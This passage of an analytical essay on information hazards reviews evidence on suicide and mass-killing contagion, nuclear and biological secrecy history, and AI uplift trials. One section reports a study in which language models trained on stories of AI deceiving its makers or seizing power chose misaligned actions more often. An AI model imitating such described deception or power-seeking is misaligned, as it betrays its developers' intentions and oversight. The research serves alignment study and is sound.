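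The method can fail if something else happened at the same time. A celebrity's death might coincide with a wave of layoffs, and the model would attribute the effect of both to the report. Such a coincidence is less likely when suicides rise in several countries, because each country would need an unrelated cause in the same weeks. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* notes that researchers found excess suicides in Canada and Australia as well as in the United States after an American actor died in 2014.

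Misclassification is harder to deal with. Coroners sometimes record a suicide as an accident or leave the cause open. If a famous death makes them more willing to record the next doubtful case as a suicide, the count will rise even if the number of suicides doesn't. These studies also treat everyone in a country as exposed to the report, so they can't show that the people who died had seen it.

The last problem is publication bias. A study that finds a rise after a famous death is more interesting than one that finds none, so researchers may be more likely to submit it and journals to print it. The average effect in the published studies will then be too high.

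### The pooled estimates

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) found 31 studies that met the criteria for their meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. They left the 11 with a serious risk of bias out of the main results.

| Reports | Studies | Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | All suicides | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
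| Celebrity's death, with the method reported | 11 | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | 5 | All suicides | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

In a country that normally has 1,000 suicides in four weeks, a ratio of 1.13 would mean 130 more deaths, with an interval of 80 to 180. The interval allows only for statistical uncertainty in the pooled studies, not for missing studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that some were missing. If none were, the less precise studies should have scattered evenly on both sides of the average, but there was a gap where studies with little or no effect should have been.

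The average also combines very different results. Studies of entertainers found a rise of 17 percent, while studies of other celebrities, including regional politicians unknown to many people, found 8 percent. Three of the fourteen studies concerned the same actor. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of the three, the overall estimate fell from 13 to 10 percent. So one cannot assume that the next case will produce a 13 percent rise.

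Some of the larger rise in deaths by the reported method may come from people who would have died anyway but switched methods. Total suicides also rose, so switching can't explain all of it. In Bostrom's terms, the report seems to create a role model hazard in addition to any data or idea hazard from the method. If so, editors who leave out the method would remove only part of the risk.

The estimate for general reporting of suicide is close to zero. This counts against the view that any mention of suicide is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests. Only five studies contributed, and at least three of them followed deaths for just one day. All five combined sensational stories, plain ones and articles about prevention, so the effects of harmful and helpful reports could have canceled out.

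Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a causal relationship between media coverage and suicide. Pirkis (2018), in *Suicide and the news and information media*, reviewed 56 studies of newspapers and also found that most supported a link, including larger rises after heavier coverage. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues are more cautious and say that before-and-after designs can't test causality. They also describe an earlier meta-analysis by Steven Stack, in which only 36 percent of findings from 55 studies showed an apparent Werther effect, though it didn't account for study quality.

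Heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide probably leads to additional deaths. Suicides rise after the report rather than before it, they rise more where the story ran and when coverage was heavier, and they have done so in several countries at once. It is hard to think of another cause that would fit all of this. This pattern is more persuasive than the number of papers, because papers that share a design also share its faults. Because of publication bias, the true average increase may be lower than 10 percent.

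### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide and what led to it. According to *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of "13 Reasons Why"*, the series did not follow several recommendations for stories about suicide, including one against showing the act graphically. In 2019, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 in April 2017 were about 29 percent higher than expected. They estimated 195 additional deaths from April through December 2017. The increase was statistically significant only among boys.

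Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, analyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Suicide among boys had been rising steeply from 2016 to 2017, before the series was released. After he removed the national trend and the tendency of one month's rate to carry over into the next, the rise among boys in April was no greater than the rise in March, and he found no effect in later months. Girls showed a small rise in April alone, but it was not statistically significant.

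The two analyses can differ even when they use the same death counts. As an invented example, suppose that earlier years predict 100 deaths in March and 100 in April, and that 125 occur in each month. Projecting the earlier years forward gives 25 additional deaths in April, which would be attributed to the series. A model that also uses the March figure would predict closer to 125 deaths in April, so the estimated effect would be small or zero. The results differ because the models give different estimates of a normal April in 2017.

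Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, defended the original result. Romer had argued that a story about a girl should affect girls more than boys. They answered that boys could also identify with the character's distress and that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age. They also suggested that advertising for the series could explain the rise in March. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, replied that the advertising would need to have had about as large an effect as the series, which went far beyond anything contagion researchers had proposed.

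Bridge and colleagues are more convincing about boys and girls, because nobody knows enough about imitation to say that it must follow the sex of the character. The objection about timing is stronger. If a rise before the release also counts as an effect of the release, many patterns would fit the hypothesis, and Bridge and colleagues would have needed to say in advance which weeks of advertising counted. Romer is not skeptical of imitation effects in general. He led an earlier study of six American cities, *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?*, which linked local television news to more suicides among people under 25.

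A separate 2019 study by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found more youth suicides than expected after the release, with a proportionally larger increase among girls. However, it used the same national death records, so it is not independent confirmation. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only two studies of fiction with no more than a moderate risk of bias, both about this series. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review devoted to *13 Reasons Why*, notes that there are few original studies, nearly all from the United States, and that other articles cite them repeatedly. The evidence that fiction leads to suicides is therefore much weaker than the evidence about news of real deaths.

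### Stories about coping, and rules for reporters

Stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis might prevent some deaths, even if stories about suicides may lead to more. Researchers call this protective effect the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until three boys remind him of another way to get what he wants. In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues examined Austrian newspaper articles and found that suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but coped in other ways.

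Stories of hope and recovery, unlike reports of deaths, can ethically be tested in randomized trials. A 2022 meta-analysis of these trials, also led by Niederkrotenthaler, found that such stories had a small effect, reducing suicidal thoughts among vulnerable participants by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trials measured thoughts shortly after reading rather than deaths. The meta-analysis found no clear effect on willingness to seek help. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, found much less research on protective stories than on harmful ones, and this is probably still true.

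Many countries now have guidelines for journalists based on this research. They advise against glorifying a suicide, describing the method or running the same story repeatedly. They recommend saying that suicide is preventable and telling readers where to find help. (In the United States and Canada, anyone can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland the Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

A change in how Vienna's newspapers reported suicides created a natural experiment. In the mid-1980s, the papers covered a series of suicides dramatically. In 1987, an Austrian suicide-prevention association issued guidelines, and the papers began to print short, plain reports or none. Suicides and attempts of the kind they had been covering fell by more than 80 percent between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low. The number had been unusually high beforehand, though, so it might have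 dropped somewhat anyway, and some people may have died by suicide in other ways.

A later analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck dealt with the second problem by counting all suicides in Austria. They estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines were introduced, with an interval from 13 to 149. The reduction was greatest in regions where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. As with Phillips's finding about circulation areas, this pattern is difficult to explain by a national trend. The guidelines therefore probably saved lives, though the wide interval leaves the number very uncertain.

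These results are relevant to evocation hazard, where the harm comes from how something is told rather than from the facts, but they don't isolate it. A story about recovery contains different facts from a story about a death, and reporters who follow the guidelines leave out some details as well as writing more plainly. A test of evocation hazard alone would need to present the same facts in a vivid version and a dry one.

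### Mass killings

Boyd and Molyneux (2021) point out in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* that publicity for a mass killing could incite someone to attack, or teach someone who already intends to attack how earlier killers did it. In Bostrom's terms, incitement is a role model hazard and teaching methods is closer to a data hazard.

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, borrowed a method from the study of earthquakes and epidemics. In their model, attacks occur at some background rate, and each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. If each one leads on average to *n* more, and the effect fades over an average of *T* days, then the additional daily rate *t* days later is:

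(*n* / *T*) × e^(−*t*/*T*)

Towers and colleagues estimated that *n* was at least 0.30 and *T* was 13 days for mass killings with firearms in the United States, defined as those with at least four deaths. By this formula, one killing adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of another on the following day, and less than 1 point two weeks later. Since each attack leads to fewer than one more on average, a chain of attacks soon dies out, but about 30 percent of the killings would result from earlier ones. They found similar contagion in school shootings, but none in shootings with fewer than four deaths, which seldom make national news.

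That contrast suggests that national coverage spreads the effect, but the model included only the dates of attacks, not their coverage. Contagion is also hard to distinguish from chance. If mass killings happened independently of each other, once every two weeks on average, which was roughly the American rate at the time, there would still be a 60 percent chance of another within 13 days of any given attack. People who notice such pairs naturally suspect a copycat.

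Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) tested whether American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 were more clustered than chance would produce, and found no significant evidence that they were. The two studies used much the same data. A temporary rise in the background rate can look like copying in a model of contagion, since both put attacks close together. A test against pure chance requires no assumption about the shape of contagion, but it may miss a modest effect in a sample of a few hundred attacks at most.

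*What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* (2018) measured publicity directly by counting online reports. Heavier coverage of one shooting was associated with the next one, even after adjusting for the order of events in time. The analysis considered only the most recent shooting, although older ones may have attracted more attention. It also couldn't separate news coverage from the growth of social media over the same years.

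Short-term contagion in mass killings is therefore possible but unproven, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for contagion after celebrity suicides. None of these methods can detect slower imitation. Some attackers have studied killings from years earlier, and their attacks would be classed as unrelated in a model where the effect fades within weeks.

### Language models trained on stories about AI

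Language models allow a more controlled test of imitation, because researchers can choose what a model learns from. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict how text continues. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that has learned from such text will behave like those machines when told it is an AI assistant. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" rather than an information hazard. Misalignment here means acting against the intentions of a system's developers.

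Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The third version's documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the fourth's described systems that behaved well.

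Each model then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
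|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The added stories of bad behavior raised misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points on the questions they covered, which had an average of 2,780 documents each. There was no increase on the textbook questions. The stories of good behavior had a far larger effect, which extended to situations the documents had not covered.

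Tice and colleagues also trained their models further to make them helpful and safe, as companies do before releasing a model. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model given stories of good behavior. The model given stories of bad behavior ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because seeing many examples had made the behavior easier to train away. Some other ways of adding stories of bad behavior did produce a lasting increase in misalignment.

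This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of suicide or mass killings, because the researchers controlled the text themselves. It is weaker evidence about information hazards. The synthetic documents present templates, but they describe invented events, so they fall outside Bostrom's definition. The filtering experiment comes closer, since web text about AI includes real research, but the filter also removed science fiction. The researchers replaced the flagged text, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, with repeated documents from the rest, and that change could have had its own effects. The models also chose between two options in an imagined situation, and a model that picks the worse option there might not act that way when it controls a real system.

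Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of good behavior to the training data reduced a model's misaligned choices more than removing discussion of dangerous AI did. Adding examples also means that developers worried about what their models learn from published work on the danger don't have to ask researchers to stop writing about it. However, the comparison favors the added text, because the team designed it around the kind of choice they were testing, while their filter was a crude list of terms.

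## How much information helps an attacker: historical records and a trial

Information may prompt people to imitate an act they hadn't planned, but it may also help someone who already wants to do harm. It might give them a method (a data hazard), show them that a weapon is possible (an idea hazard) or suggest which weapon to pursue (an attention hazard). Researchers can't run experiments on real attackers, so most of the evidence comes from documents that governments and armed groups left behind.

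### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. According to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian thinks nobody had good grounds in 1934 to believe Szilard's idea would work.

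After physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought the cautious course was to play down an unlikely prospect, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions.

A chain reaction would be possible only if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. In March, groups at Columbia and in Paris independently found that splitting atoms released some neutrons. After Fermi agreed to accept the majority's wish, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to a journal but asked the editor to hold them. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider arrangement in which physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France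 and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed, as did a group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it ever came. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted everyone would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees, especially since Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken press report had also led them to think Americans had already announced the main result.

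On 22 April, the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Weart concludes that the paper led to official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence of an idea hazard, but the Columbia group had a similar result ready, so the paper may only have hastened these programs. Any one laboratory could defeat the arrangement by publishing, so the outcome depended on the group least worried about a bomb.

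Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but most American physicists continued. Szilard withheld one of his papers and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a result without seeing its connection to a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks, the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research without government help.

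The Americans withheld Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep it secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. German physicists later made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a much rarer material that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

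Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, reached a more modest conclusion in a 2015 study of Szilard published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. But they may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Weart and Grace could both be right, since secrecy can reduce a danger that was already small.

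### What other countries inferred from the missing papers

Censors couldn't hide the idea of an atomic bomb, which had become a staple of science journalism by the early 1940s (Wellerstein, *Death dust, 1941*, 2014). They could keep new results out of print, but the missing papers were themselves a clue. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed a nuclear program too.

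Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bomb projects, thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference, though writers often tell the story as if the letter started the Soviet bomb project. Peierls was reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. A Soviet spy in London had already reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's findings by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

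Soviet officials also knew about the idea before Flerov wrote. The archive summary of *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) describes a last attempt to win support for a military program that leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticized. *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) places the turning point at the arrival of intelligence reports on British and American work, because Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The spies had supplied evidence that other governments thought a bomb was feasible.

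Flerov may still have recognized the American project about as early as the spies did. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944), addressed to the secret police chief, dates the important reports on the start of American work to 1942 and 1943. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates Stalin's decision to resume nuclear research to September 1942, five months after Flerov's letter. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the period, credits both Stalin's scientists and his spies with prompting the program. Flerov's case therefore shows that an outsider can detect a secret from missing publications, but not that the Soviet Union would have waited if American journals had disguised the gap.

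German physicists noticed the missing papers too. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein quotes a letter in which Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, recalled that they had inferred secret work abroad. But none of them expected anyone to finish a bomb during the war, and a clue that a rival is working on a weapon does little if the person who receives it thinks the rival will fail. In the summer of 1944, an aide to Hermann Göring asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg about a report that the Americans would soon drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg recalled answering that it was extremely unlikely that the Americans had one. He was right, since the first bomb was a year away, but he also couldn't imagine that they had made the necessary industrial effort, which they had.

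Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, seems to have understood that a complete denial can look suspicious. The Americans caught German agents who had come to the United States by way of Portugal, and sent false messages to Germany in their names. Groves's staff wanted to report that nobody was doing nuclear work. He overruled them and had the messages describe a small academic effort by people who had nothing to do with the project.

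Detailed secrets gave the Soviet Union more measurable help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb, and Soviet scientists closely copied it for their first test in August 1949. Holloway estimated that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean espionage saved them two or three years. This estimate is a historian's judgment about something that didn't happen, but it is one of the few attempts to measure a data hazard.

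Even with these secrets, the Soviet program remained small for most of the war. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support in September 1944. Stalin made it a top priority only in August 1945, after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. The attack proved publicly that a bomb could work, as in Bostrom's example of a demonstration that spreads an idea, but it also gave Stalin a strategic reason to want one.

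Secrets may be harder to keep in other fields than they were in nuclear physics. Few laboratories could do the crucial work in 1940, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. The approach of war also persuaded scientists to cooperate who would otherwise have refused. Ord (2022), a philosopher who studied the bomb's development for lessons about later technologies, warns against relying on its history as a guide to them.

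### The al-Qaeda memo

An al-Qaeda memo of 15 April 1999 describes an attention hazard in almost the same terms as Bostrom. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, addressed it to its military chief. In late 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda leaders had used, and he published extracts from its files, including the memo, in *The Atlantic* in 2004. The remark in *Hashmarks* about the enemy drawing attention to biological and chemical weapons comes from this memo. Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how easily people could make such weapons.

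Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) go further in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, writing that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its program. The memo is good evidence for part of this claim, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead the public. The timing also fits. In November 1997, for example, the American defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city.

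But Zawahiri was also trying to win support for a project, and his enemies' fear was a useful argument for it. He can hardly have meant that he had never heard of such weapons, since he was a trained surgeon and a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had been world news in 1995. A defector testified that al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium earlier in the 1990s, so its interest in weapons of mass destruction was probably older than the memo. Public warnings probably helped turn al-Qaeda's leaders toward biological weapons, but one memo can't show that they would have ignored these weapons otherwise.

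The case also only partly fits Bostrom's definition. As far as is publicly known, al-Qaeda never produced a usable biological weapon, which suggests that the warnings exaggerated how easy one was to make. To that extent, the group acted on false information. The warnings did accurately show that American officials were afraid. In the same memo, Zawahiri recommended finding a specialist, so he evidently didn't think his group could rely on reading alone.

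### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues write that Japan learned from this public rejection that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and that this inspired Japan's own program. If so, the treaty created an attention hazard.

The claim is mainly about Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who later ran Unit 731, where Japanese researchers killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. According to Sheldon Harris and other historians, Ishii read a report on the Protocol in the late 1920s and reasoned that a weapon bad enough to ban must be effective. This account seems to rest on later recollections rather than on anything Ishii wrote at the time, which makes it weaker evidence than Zawahiri's memo.

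Ishii also reportedly argued that biological weapons suited a country short of metals. After the war, Japanese officers told American investigators that they had feared a Soviet biological attack, though they had an obvious motive to describe the program as defensive. The large experiments began only after Japan occupied Manchuria, where the army could work far from public view and had a supply of prisoners. Many governments read the Protocol without starting a program like Ishii's. It may well have given him the idea or helped him persuade his superiors, but the evidence doesn't show that Japan's program depended on it.

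### The Nth Country Experiment

After the war, American officials tried to protect the bomb's remaining secrets, but many physicists doubted that there was much left to protect. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that in 1946 a group of them insisted that a physicist of any nationality could work out everything in their new book from an official American report and recent scientific papers.

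Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later tested this view in the Nth Country Experiment, named after whatever country might be next to get the bomb. The experiment began in 1964 and took about two and a half years. Three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, had to design a bomb powerful enough to give a small country real influence abroad. They had recently earned doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. Pipkorn left partway through.

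Dobson and Selden could use computers and some technical help, but only unclassified literature. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design on paper. The government later released the report with much of the evaluation blacked out. Dobson and Selden recalled an official telling them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

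The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s, secrecy about basic design was no longer much of an obstacle to a country with a few good physicists. Such a country would still have had to produce the nuclear material, which accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost, and build and test a device. The participants had to do none of this. Experts also gave them reliable results for tests that another country would have had to run itself. Because no second team worked with classified information, the experiment can't show how much time such information would have saved.

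### Skills that written instructions leave out

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even a good design leaves out much of what a weapons builder needs to know. They interviewed American weapons designers, who described relying on judgment acquired over years of work and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that later nuclear programs were no faster than the first, although one would expect them to be if information were the main obstacle. The Manhattan Project took about three years after the Army became involved in 1942. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale effort, even with Fuchs's information. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

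If tacit knowledge is this important, people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skills die out, as MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested. But Britain and the Soviet Union also had less money than the United States and, at first, very little uranium. These shortages could have delayed them even if they had known everything the Americans knew.

In a 2002 experiment, scientists made a virus in the laboratory, and many security analysts took this as a sign that others could soon do the same from the published method. Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that they had relied on skills their laboratory had built up over many years. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several weapons programs in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and reached a similar conclusion. In the Soviet program, written instructions from one site weren't enough for staff at another, so specialists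 had to go there and work with them.

She also found that secrecy held programs back. Managers kept groups apart to stop anyone from knowing too much, so people couldn't learn from each other's mistakes. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had already cited problems like this in a broader case for openness. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money, trained scientists and access to published research, but its attempts to use biological weapons apparently killed nobody.

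These failures show that information alone is often not enough, but it can still be dangerous, because a group that already has skilled people may lack only one fact. Lewis and colleagues make this point by comparing attackers. Even with perfect knowledge, only a large organization like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person who knew of a flaw in a bank's software could exploit it. The same biological information could be useless to a terrorist but dangerous in the hands of a hostile state.

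### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI

Language models could weaken the tacit-knowledge objection if they can answer questions and correct mistakes as a teacher does. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest randomized trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modeled the steps for making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

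The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had turned off the models' safety classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete the tasks.

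The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. The trial's designers had assumed far higher completion rates, as had the experts and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed:

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people finished with the models and five without them. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

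Other measures were more favorable to the models. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, just short of a statistically significant difference. People with the models also got further through the steps of most tasks. In a later analysis that wasn't part of the original plan, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that help from a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the interval also includes no effect and a lower chance of success.

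Mistakes in the models' advice may help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. In the transcripts, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task they often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognize such a mistake. Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

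The trial gives mixed support to the tacit-knowledge objection. Almost nobody finished the core sequence in eight weeks, even with full internet access. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which people usually learn from a mentor and which the researchers had expected novices to find difficult. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge may be easier to learn from videos and practice than they assume.

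Both groups could read the open literature, so the trial measured what a model adds to published information rather than how dangerous that information is. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much 2026 systems would help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial of newer models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

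### Cases missing from the records

Historical records probably leave out many of the cases in which secrecy worked, a weakness they share with the *Spycatcher* example. Failed secrecy leaves documents such as Joliot's cables and Zawahiri's memo, but an attacker who never thinks of a method because nobody publicized it doesn't write about it.

Small groups that abandoned weapons programs early left few papers, so historians can rarely tell whether they lacked information, skill, money or interest. Successful programs can also stay hidden. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons, yet Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Until then, anyone judging the difficulty of such work from publicly known programs would have left out the largest one.

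Historians can best judge what secrecy achieved when they have records from both sides, as they do for the carbon measurement. American papers show that Fermi held back the figure, and a captured German report shows that German physicists got it wrong. With only the American papers, historians could not tell whether withholding the figure made any difference.

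## Publication disputes in biology

Biologists argued about whether to publish dangerous results well before anyone called such results information hazards. Gregory Lewis and four colleagues applied Bostrom's term to these disputes in an article that appeared online in November 2018 and in print the next year. Lewis, Piers Millett, Anders Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie worked at Bostrom's institute, and Gigi Gronvall worked on health security at Johns Hopkins University. The five thought security rules in biology still dealt mainly with materials, such as vials of a virus, although knowledge of how to make or alter a virus was becoming the greater worry.

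### Why openness and secrecy don't form a single scale

Lewis and colleagues argue that decisions about dangerous research are not only a trade-off between the benefits of openness and those of secrecy, as debates usually assume. This is partly because so much biological research is dual-use that its findings don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous ones.

How much secrecy a finding needs also depends on who might misuse it. Publishing a dangerous fact that an expert could easily work out mostly helps defenders if the only likely attackers are a few well-staffed state programs, which probably know it already. Publishing the same fact could be a serious mistake if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because most of them would never have found it.

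Secrecy can also cause harm. Scientists may run an experiment without knowing it is dangerous, and people who could develop a treatment may not know that anyone needs one. Trying to suppress a result after news of it has spread may be worse than publishing it quietly or never mentioning it, because attackers can learn from the dispute what experts fear.

The article recommends that scientists and funders try to anticipate hazards before the work begins, ask how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. Depending on the case, that could mean full publication, secrecy or something in between, such as managed access.

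Anticipating hazards matters because scientists have strong reasons to publish once they have a result. Universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work, and funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a hazard in advance by asking what the result would add to widely available information. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something attackers lack, such as money. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they usually favor caution, since underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it.

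This advice offers good questions but no way to calculate the answers. Informed people answered the questions very differently in the cases the article describes.

### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw published work aimed at controlling mouse populations. Their altered mousepox virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 percent of the people it infected. Readers worried that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the vaccine.

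The Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what could happen. Critics answered that such information could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result, so nobody should have attempted the experiment. If so, the case against publishing is also weaker, because a skilled attacker could have predicted it too. A less skilled attacker might still have learned something from the paper or the headlines about it.

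Some experts thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues lean toward caution. A release of vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization, and they think the paper gave attackers a fairly large part of the information they would need, so disclosing it required a stronger justification. Nobody knows whether the result in mice would apply to smallpox in people, and testing this would be reckless.

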